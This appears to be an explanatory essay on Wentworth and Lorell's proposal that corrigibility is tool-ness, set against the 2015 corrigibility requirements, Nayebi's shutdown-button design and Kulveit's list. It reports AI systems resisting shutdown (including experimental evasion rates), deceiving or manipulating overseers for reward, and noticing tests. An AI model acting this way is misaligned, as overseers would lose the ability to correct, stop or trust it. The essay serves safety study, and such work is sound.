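# Is corrigibility just tool-ness? Wentworth and Lorell's proposal

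## What is corrigibility, and why look for one idea behind it?

An AI system is corrigible if it lets people oversee it, correct it or shut it down without resisting or deceiving them. On 28 June 2024, John Wentworth and David Lorell published *Corrigibility = Tool-ness?* on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the debate about keeping advanced AI under human control. They proposed that a system is corrigible exactly to the extent that it is useful to think of it as a tool.

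Wentworth and Lorell's central example of a corrigible object is a screwdriver, which nobody worries will resist correction. They think the hard part is keeping whatever makes a screwdriver easy to control in a system that is far more general and intelligent. Researchers had been trying to define that property for about ten years, mostly by listing what a corrigible system should and should not do.

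### Why a goal gives a reason to resist

Suppose engineers build an AI system to run a factory and mistakenly give it the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. They notice the mistake and want to switch it off. If the system can predict that being switched off would stop paperclip production, it will prefer to disable the switch, because it judges actions only by how many paperclips result. It has the same reason to resist a change of goal, since it would make fewer paperclips if it pursued something else. It would have these reasons even without malice or a fear of death. Understanding that its makers meant something different wouldn't remove them either. As Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) point out in *Corrigibility*, such a system has a reason to hide the mismatch from its makers.

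Making paperclips is the system's terminal goal here, which means the system pursues it for its own sake. Staying switched on is an instrumental goal, or subgoal, which the system pursues only because it helps to make paperclips. Staying switched on would also help a system whose terminal goal was to cure a disease or win at chess, and so would acquiring money and computers. Very different terminal goals tend to lead to the same subgoals, and researchers call this tendency instrumental convergence.

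Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, disputes how much the argument proves. He objects that a subgoal may serve one of an agent's goals and still conflict with others. An agent that also cares about people's preferences may do worse by its own standards if it resists when they try to shut it down. Thorstad also discusses an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of mathematics problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger their shutdown. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 (all since superseded), evaded shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. When instructed to allow it, o3 still evaded it in 2 per cent of runs, GPT-5 in none and Grok 4 in 72 per cent. Researchers at Google DeepMind then eliminated the behaviour in three models by spelling out how to comply. So having a goal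 is not enough to make a system resist shutdown, but there is a pressure towards resistance that designers have to remove.

### The requirements of 2015

The term comes from the paper by Soares and colleagues: Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford. MIRI's *New paper* (2014) announced its release in October 2014, and a workshop in Austin, Texas, hosted it the following January. By their definition a corrigible agent tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction. At the least, it

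1. tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off;
2. does not try to manipulate or deceive them;
3. tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least reports the breakage;
4. preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down even as it modifies itself or creates new subsystems, which means that any agent it builds must be corrigible too.

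Soares and colleagues then tried to specify a goal that would produce just a small part of this, good behaviour around a shutdown button. The obvious approach is to give the agent its ordinary goal until somebody presses the button, and then a fixed reward *c* for shutting down, but whether this works depends on the size of *c*.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose an undisturbed run is worth 10 to the paperclip system, and there is an even chance that the engineers press the button. The system can mislead them, which cuts that chance to one in ten but lowers the value of an undisturbed run to 9. If *c* is 5, honesty has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5 and misleading them has 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 5 = 8.6, so the system misleads them. If *c* is 12, the system instead does better by alarming the engineers. If this also lowers the value of an undisturbed run to 9 but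 makes them press the button nine times in ten, its expected value is 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 12 = 11.7, compared with 11 for behaving normally. Soares and colleagues proved that both failures occur in general when *c* is too low or too high. In this small example, the system gains nothing from either kind of manipulation if the reward is exactly 10, but none of the constructions they examined demonstrably met all their conditions.

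Soares and colleagues also considered and rejected adding penalties for behaviors such as deception and blocking the shutdown button. If an agent has a reason to mislead its programmers, penalizing "deception" gives it a reason to look for ways of misleading them that the definition of deception doesn't cover. They compared this approach to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to counteract the heating coil. They wanted an agent that never had such incentives.

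This is some of the background to Wentworth and Lorell's complaint that the lists "sound like scattered wishlists". The four requirements are sensible, but a designer can't use them to work out what a fifth would be, or to judge whether a proposed fifth belongs. A capable system will meet situations that nobody foresaw when drawing up the list. If designers had an account of what the items have in common, they could at least work out what corrigible behaviour would be in those situations.

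### How far a list can go

Some researchers still work from lists. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, works from the conditions that Soares and colleagues set for the shutdown button alone, a narrower list than the four requirements. The agent must shut down when someone presses the button, have no incentive to prevent or cause the press, build only successors that obey the button, and otherwise pursue its ordinary goal.

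Nayebi's agent has five utility functions, which score deference to the human, preservation of the off switch, truthfulness, low impact on the world and, last, success at the task. Their weights are far enough apart that success at the task can never outweigh a breach of the safety terms. The agent and the human play a game in which neither sees the whole situation. The agent can disable the switch and act, wait for the human's approval, or turn itself off. For a single round, Nayebi proves that an optimal agent always waits, leaves the switch working, tells the truth and keeps its impact to a minimum, and within those limits does the task as well as it can.

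A further theorem covers many rounds, agents that create other agents, and imperfectly learned utility functions. It puts an upper limit on the probability of failure if the learning errors are small and every new agent inherits the five functions. To show that the human also benefits, Nayebi assumes that the human presses the button whenever the action looks worse than shutdown, and that shutdown is not itself harmful on average.

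The many-round theorem requires the safety margins to exceed a quantity that grows with the agent's concern for later rounds. This condition is stricter than it looks, because under Nayebi's definitions it can be met only if a reward in the next round counts for less than a ninth as much as the same reward now. The upper limit on failure then grows more than ninefold with each added round, so the guarantee for long tasks is much weaker than the single-round result.

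Nayebi also proves that no single reward signal can satisfy all the button conditions across a class of environments in which, among other things, the agent can tamper with its own reward. This is a good reason not to reduce corrigibility to one number for a system to maximise, but it isn't evidence against a single *concept* of corrigibility. Such a concept might explain why these five functions belong together.

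### Yudkowsky's hard problem

Yudkowsky had himself suggested that such a concept might exist. Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility*, an encyclopedia article from 2017 or earlier, sets the task of building an agent that sees itself as its programmers see it, as an unfinished and possibly faulty system that an outside force is rightly trying to correct. If its calculations favoured some drastic action, such an agent would treat this as a possible sign of error and check with the programmers first.

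Ordinary uncertainty about goals does not produce this attitude. An AI might not know its true goal but believe that it depends on what is in its programmers' heads. If the AI does not also doubt its own formula for learning from them, it might take the programmers apart to learn everything about them, update its beliefs, and go ahead with no further use for their opinion.

The hope is that the right attitude has a fairly simple core. Human values are full of details particular to humans, but the principle behind corrigibility might be the same if aliens or another AI were building the AI. Yudkowsky looks for this principle by imagining an AI, prone to various errors, that builds a second AI. The first AI asks how it would want the second to behave where those errors have affected the second's design. The answers might generalise to how people would want the first AI to behave towards them.

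This is a conjecture, and Yudkowsky was wary of relying on it. If nobody can state the principle formally and check it, an AI might seem corrigible while it is less intelligent than people but behave differently once it is more intelligent. Arbital therefore recommends keeping specific safeguards, such as a reliable suspend button, with the central principle as a second line of defence.

The passage about an AI building an AI helped change Wentworth's mind about corrigibility. He had mostly ignored the idea, partly because the lists did not seem to describe one thing and partly because MIRI's attempts to formalise it had conflicted with the standard model of an agent that maximises expected utility. In 2022 he went back to those attempts and found them less discouraging than their reputation, because all that had happened was that people had tried a few fixes and failed. A conversation with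 Yudkowsky also persuaded him that aiming at human values instead would not avoid the mathematical problems, since people value being able to correct their machines. He came away thinking that corrigibility might be a natural concept, though he was not convinced.

He also advised anyone formalising the concept to start from the case of an error-prone AI building another. Wentworth and Lorell call Yudkowsky's description "extremely meta", which is fair, because he explains where to look for the principle without stating it. In their 2024 proposal, they look for it in how people make plans and what lets a tool fit into those plans, rather than starting from the case he suggested.

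### Christiano's sense of the word

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, uses the word more broadly. In *Corrigibility*, Christiano (2017) wants an AI system to help its users find and correct its mistakes, stay informed about what it is doing, and keep effective control of their resources. A system that cares about what its overseer wants in the short term would do these things because the overseer wants them, without a special mechanism for the off switch. It would also want its successors to serve the overseer better than it does. Christiano therefore describes corrigibility as a "broad basin of attraction", meaning that a system that starts out close enough to corrigible tends to become more so.

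A later example of Christiano's shows why there might be a real boundary around this property. A cleaner breaks a valuable vase while the owner is out. The cleaner can admit it, clear away the pieces and say nothing, make a feeble attempt to hide the loss, or buy an identical vase and lie elaborately to back it up. The owner rates each of the first three lower than the one before. The last is the worst, but the owner never finds out and gives it the highest rating. High ratings come from two separate groups of behaviour, honest service and successful deception, with poorly rated half-measures between them. Christiano calls the honest group corrigible. The gap is an intuition so far, and he concedes that nobody can write down a measure of similarity between behaviours under which the two groups are separate.

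Wentworth and Lorell say in a footnote that Christiano's concept is related to Yudkowsky's but has "much weaker safety properties", without giving a reason. One possible reason is that Christiano expects systems to *learn* corrigibility from human supervision, and he grants that this won't protect us adequately if the learning itself fails in unfamiliar conditions. The vase example suggests another. Honesty keeps the owner informed about the vase but doesn't prevent it from breaking, and a tool with few side effects is supposed to do both. Wentworth and Lorell set out to explain Yudkowsky's concept.

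### Tools and "tool AI"

The word "tool" has been used in this field since at least May 2012, when Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) for neglecting the difference between tools and agents. A forum post from the same month, *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, reproduces the argument. Google Maps is a tool in this sense because it scores possible routes and displays the best one, which the user is free to ignore. Karnofsky argues that a tool and an agent can both start by calculating the action that would maximise some quantity. The agent then carries out the action, whereas the tool explains its calculation to the user. Karnofsky considers it a category error to describe such a tool as "wanting" anything, and so sees no reason to expect it to deceive.

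Yudkowsky replied in June. LessWrong's reference page, *Tool AI*, summarises his reply as a list of ways tool AI runs into similar difficulties of specification and safety. Much of the trouble comes from having the program explain its plans. A program that can invent plans beyond human understanding must also choose what to tell people about them, and if it chooses the words that score best on some measure, those words may do harm. One reader imagined asking a program for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program truthfully reports that the patient will soon die of it, and the patient commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

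That dispute was about whether an AI should advise or act. In Wentworth and Lorell's proposal, a system can be a good or bad tool whichever it does. Their model of a tool is a screwdriver, which acts directly on the world and gives no advice. A program that only displays text could still be a bad tool. They allow that a corrigible system might have wants or maximise something, but they don't assume it.

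## How could being a good tool make a system corrigible?

Wentworth and Lorell published *What is a Tool?* on 25 June 2024, three days before they proposed that corrigibility is tool-ness. They start with how people plan, because they think of a tool as something that fills a particular kind of hole in a plan.

### Plans with gaps

A partial plan, as Wentworth and Lorell use the term, leaves gaps that look easy enough to fill later. For example, someone driving from San Francisco to Las Vegas might plan to take Interstate 5 down the Central Valley, turn off near Bakersfield, cross the Mojave Desert and join the highway from Los Angeles. The driver can set off without having decided how to get out of San Francisco, which exits to take in Bakersfield, where to buy petrol or whether to stop at the museum in Boron.

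Some gaps in plans are similar and recur often. Plans to put up a shelf, mend a chair or open a computer all require turning a screw, and few people think in advance about how they will do it. Such gaps form a cluster of similar subproblems, and a tool is whatever makes that cluster easy to solve. It needn't be a physical object. When a reader asked about governments and markets, the reply was that the account should also work for them and for proof techniques in mathematics.

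Another reader couldn't see why the gaps mattered. This reader argued that someone who had never heard of screwdrivers probably wouldn't put off working out how to get one tightly fastened piece of metal out of another. People put it off because they already have a screwdriver. If so, a subproblem that has a tool was never really a gap, and we could just say that tools are for subproblems in general.

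The reader has a point about which comes first, and Wentworth and Lorell say that owning a screwdriver leads people to make more plans with screws in them. The gaps still matter to the argument about corrigibility, though. A planner who has settled every other detail can use a custom solution with all kinds of side effects, after checking that none is harmful. But when a planner leaves a gap, neither the planner nor the toolmaker knows what the rest of the plan will be, so whatever fills the gap has to be safe to use alongside things that nobody has decided yet.

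### Leaving the rest of the plan alone

A partial plan is only useful if its gaps can be filled mostly independently. For example, the right exit in Bakersfield has almost nothing to do with the best way out of San Francisco. When the driver's choices affect each other, they do so mostly through a few quantities, such as the time each one takes. This loose coupling is called modularity. Without it, the driver would have to plan the whole trip at once.

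A tool can do its own job and still disrupt the rest of a project. Wentworth and Lorell imagine a screwdriver that sprays flames out of the back when somebody turns it, which makes it useless for most work in a wooden building. They also imagine one that switches the lights on and off, doubles the growth of the nearest patch of grass and posts pictures of the user's hand to Instagram. This one is less dangerous, but builders need steady light, and the grass would need extra mowing. The flames might do no harm on bare concrete, but people use screwdrivers in a huge variety of projects, and the maker can't know which ones, so a good screwdriver has to leave other things alone in nearly all of them. For Wentworth and Lorell, this is part of what it *means* for a tool to solve a cluster of subproblems.

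Small risks of interference add up quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that a plan has 20 subproblems besides the one a tool solves, and that the tool has an independent 5 per cent chance of upsetting each of them. The plan's chance of surviving is then 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36 per cent. If the risk to each subproblem is 0.1 per cent, the plan survives about 98 per cent of the time. With 200 other subproblems, the same 0.1 per cent risk lowers survival to 82 per cent, and the risk would have to fall to 0.01 per cent to bring it back to 98. A tool used in larger plans therefore has to pose proportionally less risk to each subproblem. These figures depend on the risks being independent. A fire tends to destroy everything together, so a tool with a 5 per cent chance of starting one would spare the plan 95 per cent of the time, however many subproblems the plan had.

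If making paperclips is one gap in the factory owner's plans, the rest of those plans may include servicing the machines, changing the product or selling the building, and the owner may need to switch the system off for any of these. A system that disables its switch interferes with all of them. A system that lies about its output also interferes, because the owner bases other decisions on its reports. Wentworth and Lorell draw part of this connection to corrigibility themselves when they count a tool preserving or copying itself outside its task as a long-range side effect.

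The words "outside its task" leave a difficulty, because the task itself may require the system to stay switched on overnight. If the system then blocks the switch, it protects its own subproblem at the expense of the owner's other plans. A good tool would have to let the owner switch it off. Wentworth and Lorell say only that a tool "roughly preserves" modularity, and they don't specify how much of its own task it should give up to do so. Nayebi's design always puts safety before the task.

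### What comes with an errand

In a footnote to *Corrigibility = Tool-ness?*, Wentworth and Lorell give their best guess at what separates a subproblem from a standalone goal. Someone who goes out to buy yoghurt also intends, without saying so, not to spend all their savings, die on the way or turn Japan into computronium, an imagined material that does nothing but compute. Buying yoghurt is one small part of what they plan to do in life, and a solution that wrecked their other plans wouldn't count as a solution. An outermost objective has no such limits because it isn't part of a larger plan. Someone who cared only about buying yoghurt, for example, would have nothing else to save their money for.

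On this view, the engineers in the paperclip factory mistakenly made an outermost objective out of something that people only ever want as a subproblem. Wentworth and Lorell add that most of what people call problems in daily life are subproblems. In *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing* (January 2025), they developed the contrast between subproblems and outermost objectives as a difference between instrumental and terminal goals.

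The unstated limits are harder to write down. One reader suggested that a subproblem only roughly represents what somebody really wants, so a system that pursues it hard enough will solve the subproblem without achieving what the person wanted, unless it also respects the background goals. A reply to a question about how to formalise subproblems proposed starting from the standard methods for breaking up optimisation problems. One textbook method puts a price on whatever the parts of a problem share. On the road trip, the driver could set a value on an hour of the day and stop at the museum only if the visit is worth more than the hour it takes. This would take the rest of the trip into account without anyone needing to know the route out of San Francisco. "Don't spend all your savings" could work in a similar way, as a price on money. But somebody has to know in advance which things the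 parts share, and a capable system might interfere with other parts in ways nobody has priced.

### Seeing and steering

A system could have no side effects and still do its job badly, and the user might not find out until the end. Wentworth and Lorell observe that nearly every problem is much easier when people can see what is going on and correct it along the way. Their example is a power drill. The torque rises suddenly as a screw goes all the way in, and if the drill gives the user no sign of this, they will strip a lot of screws and crack a lot of wood. Not driving the screw too far is part of the job, even though nobody says so, and the user can only manage it by noticing the change and easing off in time.

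Wentworth and Lorell say that nearly all subproblems require visibility and correctability in practice, but that these properties are "not part of the 'defining concept' of a tool". This part of the argument therefore has a weaker basis than the part about side effects, because it rests on an observation about the problems people happen to have. There are exceptions to that observation. For example, nobody can steer a signal flare once it is alight, but it is still a good tool for attracting rescuers.

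Very reliable tools are a more awkward exception. A drill has to give feedback because wood varies and hands slip. If it stopped at the right depth every time, the feedback would be much less useful. People most want corrigibility in systems that are more capable than they are, and on ordinary jobs those systems may rarely make the mistakes that feedback catches. The everyday reason for keeping them visible and correctable could then weaken, even though the safety reason would remain.

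There are at least two reasons to want even a tool that never makes mistakes to be correctable. First, the user of a drill may have chosen the wrong place for the hole, so it is useful to be able to stop halfway. Second, as Wentworth (2025) mentions in passing in *What is the alignment problem*, solving one subproblem turns up information that other parts of the plan may need. Neither reason shows that a system must accept correction in *every* case, which is what Soares and colleagues asked for. In 2024 Wentworth and Lorell suggested only that corrigibility is "maybe synonymous" with being a good tool.

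### Why "usefully thought of as" a tool?

Wentworth and Lorell say that we think of a thing as corrigible insofar as it is *usefully thought of* as a good tool. They chose this wording over the shorter claim that a thing is corrigible insofar as it is a good tool, because everything up to this point describes how someone making plans thinks. It doesn't yet identify anything in the world that an engineer could measure.

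*3C's*, which Wentworth and Lorell published on 3 July 2024, describes a method for getting from one to the other. The first step, cognition, is to ask what it means for one mind to see something in a certain way. The second, convergence, is to ask which patterns in the world lead different minds to see it the same way. The third, corroboration, is to ask what else follows from those patterns and whether it fits the original idea. Their main example is purpose. People knew thousands of years ago that a heron's body was suited to some end, although they were wrong about what had made it so, so they must have recognised something about the heron itself. Wentworth and Lorell tentatively suggest that its parts are all in improbable states that point in a consistent direction. If so, it should be possible to prove that this pattern appears more or less only where something has been optimising.

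The evidence that minds agree about tools comes from a familiar experience. People can't tell what a strange object in a kitchen drawer is for until they see somebody use it to stone a cherry. One to three examples are often enough to make a tool's purpose obvious. The pattern people recognise must lie partly in how the object is used, since they couldn't work out its purpose by inspecting it. They must also have had the idea of the job already, because one example couldn't otherwise teach them so much.

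This last step comes from an argument about how children learn words in Wentworth and Lorell's earlier post *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics*. Suppose a child sees a million bits of information, and a new word could stand for any yes-or-no property of what the child sees. There are 2 to the power of 2^1,000,000 such properties, so singling one out would take 2^1,000,000 bits of information, far more than there are atoms in the known universe. Children often learn a word from one or two examples, so they must already have a small number of candidate meanings in mind, and an example only has to show which one the word refers to. Similarly, one demonstration might be enough to match a tool to a cluster of subproblems that the onlooker already has in mind.

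### Do people carve up plans in the same way?

For this to work, different people need to have roughly the same clusters. In a small test of this in the semantics post, Lorell ran a standard clustering program twice, from different starting points, on four measurements of each of about 150 iris flowers. Each run's labels carried about 1.57 bits of information, close to the amount needed to pick out one of three equally common groups. Knowing a flower's label in one run left only 0.22 bits of uncertainty about its label in the other. The two runs found nearly the same groups, but they started with a lot in common, since both used the same program, flowers and measurements. Wentworth and Lorell also say that such clusters are nowhere near rich enough to capture the meanings of most ordinary words.

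Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove a much more general result in *Natural Latents*. In their setup, Alice and Bob make the same predictions about a pair of observations, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different hidden variables. Each variable accounts for the whole connection between the observations, so once you know its value, knowing X₁ doesn't help you predict X₂. Alice wants to be sure that anybody who knows the value of Bob's variable can work out hers, whatever variable Bob has chosen. She can be sure of this exactly when she can work out her variable from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is an example. You can work it out from any large chunk of the gas, and once you know it, the details of one chunk don't help you predict the details of another.

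Alice needs this condition because Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his hidden variable, and he must be able to work out hers from whichever he uses. The theorem also holds approximately: if the conditions on the hidden variables nearly hold, Bob's variable nearly determines Alice's. This is progress on the question of when two minds must share a concept.

It doesn't settle the matter for tools, because Alice and Bob must first agree on how to divide what they see into X₁ and X₂. Two planners may not divide their plans in the same way. One might leave a single gap for hanging a picture, while another leaves separate gaps for finding a stud, choosing a screw and driving it in, so they would be sorting different lists of gaps into groups. In *What is a Tool?*, Wentworth and Lorell call agreement about the gaps "a wide-open problem". The problem isn't among the next bottlenecks that Wentworth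 lists in *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), which include how to represent the information that natural latents pick out and how to find the laws that connect high-level quantities.

The other open questions in the 2024 proposal mostly depend on this one. A side effect is something that may interfere with the plan outside the subproblem, so nobody can say exactly what counts as one without knowing where the subproblem ends. If a system books a flight and gives the airline the traveller's passport number, that is part of the booking. If it also enrols the traveller in the airline's loyalty scheme, some people will be grateful and others will feel that it has meddled. Visibility and correctability also need precise definitions. A program may record everything it does in ten thousand pages of logs without its user learning anything from them. Wentworth and Lorell also don't know whether few side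 effects, visibility and correctability are together enough to make something a tool, or whether something else is needed.

Wentworth and Lorell want answers because they hope to replace an intuition about safety with something that people can prove or test. Their method gives them some freedom in deciding what counts as success, because if a derived property doesn't fit the original idea, they may either revise the account or conclude that the original idea was wrong. That is reasonable when the starting point is a vague intuition, but it makes the proposal harder to refute. They use this freedom when they compare tool-ness with the researcher Jan Kulveit's list of requirements and reject some of the items.

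### New tools change the plans

The clusters also change as people get new tools. People with a screwdriver make more plans that involve screws, so a new tool can reshape the cluster it was meant to serve or create a new one. Wentworth and Lorell call this "loopiness", and compare it to the way cars and trucks form two natural groups only as long as manufacturers don't build vehicles in between. They think it explains why people sometimes need tens of examples to grasp what a new tool is for. People learn a little about the tool, change their plans because of it, and then revise their idea of what it does. Wentworth and Lorell say this process eventually settles down.

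People have had plenty of time to get used to screwdrivers, but a capable AI system could change many kinds of plan at once, and its makers might replace it before people had adjusted. It is also unclear what counts as a side effect. Drivers who always have a navigation app may stop learning routes and start making plans that only work if the app does. Switching it off would then cause far more trouble than it would have at the start, even though the app has never resisted anybody. This dependence is a large side effect if we judge by the plans people made before they had the app, but not if we judge by the plans they make now, which the app is meant to serve. Wentworth and Lorell don't yet say which set of plans to use.

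## Does the account cover what people want from a corrigible AI?

Wentworth and Lorell tested their account on a list of fifteen items that Jan Kulveit wrote in June 2022. Yudkowsky was then drafting principles of corrigibility for a piece of fiction, and in *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag* he challenged readers to write better ones. He wanted principles that designers could build into a limited AI so that it would carry out one task, or one kind of task, without destroying the world. Kulveit brainstormed his list in about forty minutes, and one reply called it the best so far.

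| Kulveit's item, in plain words | Wentworth and Lorell's verdict |
|---|---|
| 1. The AI pays a penalty for acquiring resources | A version of few side effects |
| 2. The AI is unsure what its task is and asks people | A version of visibility and correctability |
| 3. The AI ultimately wants to stop existing, and finishing the task is the simplest way to get there | A version of few side effects |
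| 4. Every step of reasoning has a cost, small at first and then steep | Doesn't follow |
| 5. The AI settles for a good enough result (satisficing) | Follows only where optimising harder does damage |
| 6. The AI is short-sighted (myopia) | Intuitively central |
| 7. Disturbing certain unrelated things, unknown to the AI, brings a large penalty (tripwires) | A version of few side effects |
| 8. Small, fast outside systems react to unusual behaviour (watchdogs) | A version of visibility and correctability |
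| 9. The AI can't tell whether it is in a simulation | They reject it |
| 10–13. Models of human approval, ethics and the law, and adversarial checks on plans | They set these aside as oversight mechanisms |
| 14. The AI consists of separate modules that exchange messages people can interpret | Doesn't follow; they disagree on whether it should |
| 15. A separate "translator" system explains the AI in human terms | They reject it as a requirement |

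### How good are the matches?

On some items, tool-ness improves on the original. Kulveit suggested measuring resource acquisition by mutual information, which is how much knowing the AI's state would help you guess the state of a distant thing, such as an asteroid. Wentworth and Lorell doubt that this measure is enough, and two cases support them. An AI that tracks the asteroid through a telescope shares a lot of information with it but doesn't affect it. An AI that is certain to blow the asteroid up shares none, because the asteroid is destroyed whatever state the AI is in. Asking whether the AI interferes with anyone's plans gives the right answer in both cases, though nobody knows how to calculate that interference.

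Item 3 also seems to make more sense as a point about tools. One reader of Kulveit's list objected that a powerful AI that wanted not to exist might destroy the world so that nobody could rebuild it. Another reader interpreted the item more charitably, comparing the AI to a teacher who hopes the students will learn enough to manage alone. Wentworth and Lorell keep only the useful part, that a tool doesn't preserve or copy itself outside its task. Destroying the world would be an enormous side effect, which a tool should avoid.

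The account fits item 2 less closely. Wentworth and Lorell say only that the item loosely refers to visibility and correctability. But people can watch and redirect a tool without the tool being unsure of its task, and a simple tool like a screwdriver doesn't ask for instructions. One reader thought being unsure of the task sounded more like being useful for a wide range of problems.

Wentworth and Lorell use "myopia" to mean having no long-range goals beyond the task the user intended, rather than the usual sense of caring much less about later rewards than about earlier ones. A system that manages a forest for fifty years could therefore still be a good tool. They think it might be possible to derive this kind of myopia from modularity, but they haven't done so.

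Wentworth and Lorell's argument is stronger on satisficing. A tool doesn't have to do a mediocre job, and optimising a solution very hard is fine until it causes side effects or makes the system harder to inspect or correct. Satisficing doesn't guarantee safety anyway. An AI that needs only a hundred paperclips might still take over the building to raise its chance of getting them from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent.

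### Are the misses only "nice-to-haves"?

That leaves four items that tool-ness doesn't deliver. Wentworth and Lorell say the list bundles in various "nice-to-haves" that aren't necessary for corrigibility itself.

This is plausible for the penalty on reasoning, since a chess program that thinks for longer is no harder to switch off, and for the translator, since a screwdriver is easy to control without one. They concede that some powerful systems might need a translator to be visible and correctable at all.

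Wentworth and Lorell reject item 9 because, they argue, something has already gone wrong if a corrigible system is reasoning about simulations. That may be true, but the item is meant for cases where something has gone wrong. An AI that can't tell a test from real use has a reason to behave well in both. Developers already have to consider whether a model can tell it is being tested. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) used AI agents to improve the behaviour of larger models, and rejected methods that made a model more aware of being in a test.

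Lorell leans slightly towards including item 14, and Wentworth slightly against. The item concerns whether people can see inside the tool, whereas a drill's feedback only concerns what the tool is doing to the wood. That feedback is enough for a drill, but a capable AI might get good results from reasoning that would lead to bad results elsewhere, which is an argument for Lorell's side. However, in a variant of the vase example, Christiano imagined an overseer who inspects an AI's thoughts, and successful deception again earns a high rating.

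Wentworth and Lorell's method makes the test as a whole too easy, because it lets them count any item that fits as support for the account and dismiss any item that doesn't as not part of corrigibility. They give reasons for leaving items out, but the main one is that screwdrivers work without them, and Wentworth and Lorell themselves chose the screwdriver as their central example. A list that could count against the account would need items that are clearly part of corrigibility, whatever one thinks of tools.

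Kulveit's list answers a different question. According to a reply to the challenge, a "principle" was something designers could build in to make corrigible behaviour harder to leave or dangerous behaviour harder to reach. "Doesn't try to hypnotise you" would be true of a corrigible AI, but it isn't a principle in this sense because it doesn't specify anything to build. So most of Kulveit's items are safeguards. A tripwire is no more part of the meaning of corrigibility than a fence is part of what it means for a horse to be tame, and it would be odd to expect a definition to imply every safeguard. Whether the account matches or misses an item on the list is therefore weaker evidence about the account than it seems.

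### The requirements of 2015

Soares and colleagues' four requirements are a better test, because they describe how a corrigible agent behaves and because Yudkowsky, whose concept Wentworth and Lorell want to explain, helped write them. Wentworth and Lorell didn't apply their account to these requirements, so what follows is an inference from it.

The first requirement, tolerating shutdown and alteration, is hardest to derive in the middle of a task. Suppose a system is moving a company's records to a new database and the owner presses stop two-thirds of the way through. Stopping there might leave the records in a mess, so avoiding side effects could be a reason to carry on. The reason to stop has to come from correctability, but the everyday basis for correctability weakens when the system makes fewer mistakes than its owner. Soares and colleagues, however, define a corrigible system as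 one that cooperates with whatever its *creators regard* as a correction, even if they are wrong. Wentworth and Lorell could add correctability to the definition of a tool, but then they would be starting their own list of requirements.

The word "creators" causes another difficulty, since a tool serves whoever is using it, not necessarily whoever made it. If the company that built an AI wants to stop it while a customer is using it, the customer may see this as interference with a good plan. Wentworth and Lorell mention that an external watchdog might not be the user, but they don't discuss whose correction should take priority.

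Tool-ness covers part of the second requirement, which forbids manipulation and deception. A system that lies about its work isn't visible, and one that manipulates its user's other decisions has side effects. But a system that manipulates people well enough can get them to change the plans it would otherwise upset. If the paperclip system persuades the factory owner to want only paperclips, it no longer interferes with the owner's other plans, because the owner has dropped them.

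As with the navigation app, the verdict depends on whether we go by the plans from before the persuasion or after it. Going by the earlier plans would count the persuasion as a side effect, but good advice changes plans too. An owner who learns that nobody is buying paperclips *should* reconsider. The account doesn't yet distinguish manipulation from advice, so it can't rule out one without ruling out the other. It also concerns effects, whereas MIRI's *Corrigibility in AI systems* defines corrigible agents by their incentives. A system that tells the truth only because it would be caught lying has few side effects for now. Wentworth and Lorell require side effects to stay low across a wide range of contexts, which narrows this gap if those contexts include some where the system wouldn't be caught.

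Tool-ness only partly covers the third requirement, that an AI repair broken safety measures or at least report them. A good car has a warning light for its brakes, so it seems natural for a tool to report its own faults. But Wentworth and Lorell say that a good tool solves its subproblem and "does little else". A system that noticed a broken shutdown button on another machine and tried to fix it would be going beyond its task, and even mentioning the button might go beyond it. Here tool-ness conflicts with the 2015 requirement, and each has some merit. People would like an AI to report a broken safeguard wherever it finds one, but they might not want it to decide for itself which machines need repair.

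Tool-ness also gives a reason for part of the last requirement, that new subsystems and successors must be corrigible too. If a system sets up a helper program to finish its task and the helper deletes someone else's files, the deletion is a side effect of the original system's work, however many programs lie in between. It is less clear that correctability carries over. Someone who can see and stop the original system may have no way to stop the helper, and avoiding side effects doesn't rule this out if the helper does its job well. The user would need to be able to correct the original system and everything it sets up, which is a stronger condition than Wentworth and Lorell state.

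### What the user has to do

On Wentworth and Lorell's account, the user of a powerful corrigible AI has to work out what they want and what problems they face, then split off subproblems for the AI to solve. "Figure out what I should want, and then do that" isn't a task for a tool. A user could make figuring out what they should want their main problem, but they would still have to divide it into subproblems themselves.

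Wentworth and Lorell conclude that nobody can just ask such an AI to "solve alignment", because there is no corrigible way to perform a task that the user is confused about. This claim is too broad. Whether it holds depends on what the user is confused about. A mathematician who has no idea how to prove a theorem can still say what would count as a proof, and that is enough to give the problem to the AI. The user doesn't need a formal specification either, since, as Wentworth and Lorell point out, nobody writes one for a screwdriver. Their conclusion is much more convincing when the user doesn't know what success would look like.

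Two studies from August 2026 show how much this matters in practice. Chen and colleagues had AI agents try to reduce ten measurable failures, including deception and flattery, in small open models. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour and got a score. A method's score on a benchmark was the share of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect result that it closed, so raising a model from 40 to 70 per cent scored a half. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these scores over three to five benchmarks, so a method got zero overall if even one benchmark didn't improve.

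On all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The agents beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven failures the researchers tackled. The comparison is a little unfair, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. The agents did equally well whether or not they started from a researcher's idea.

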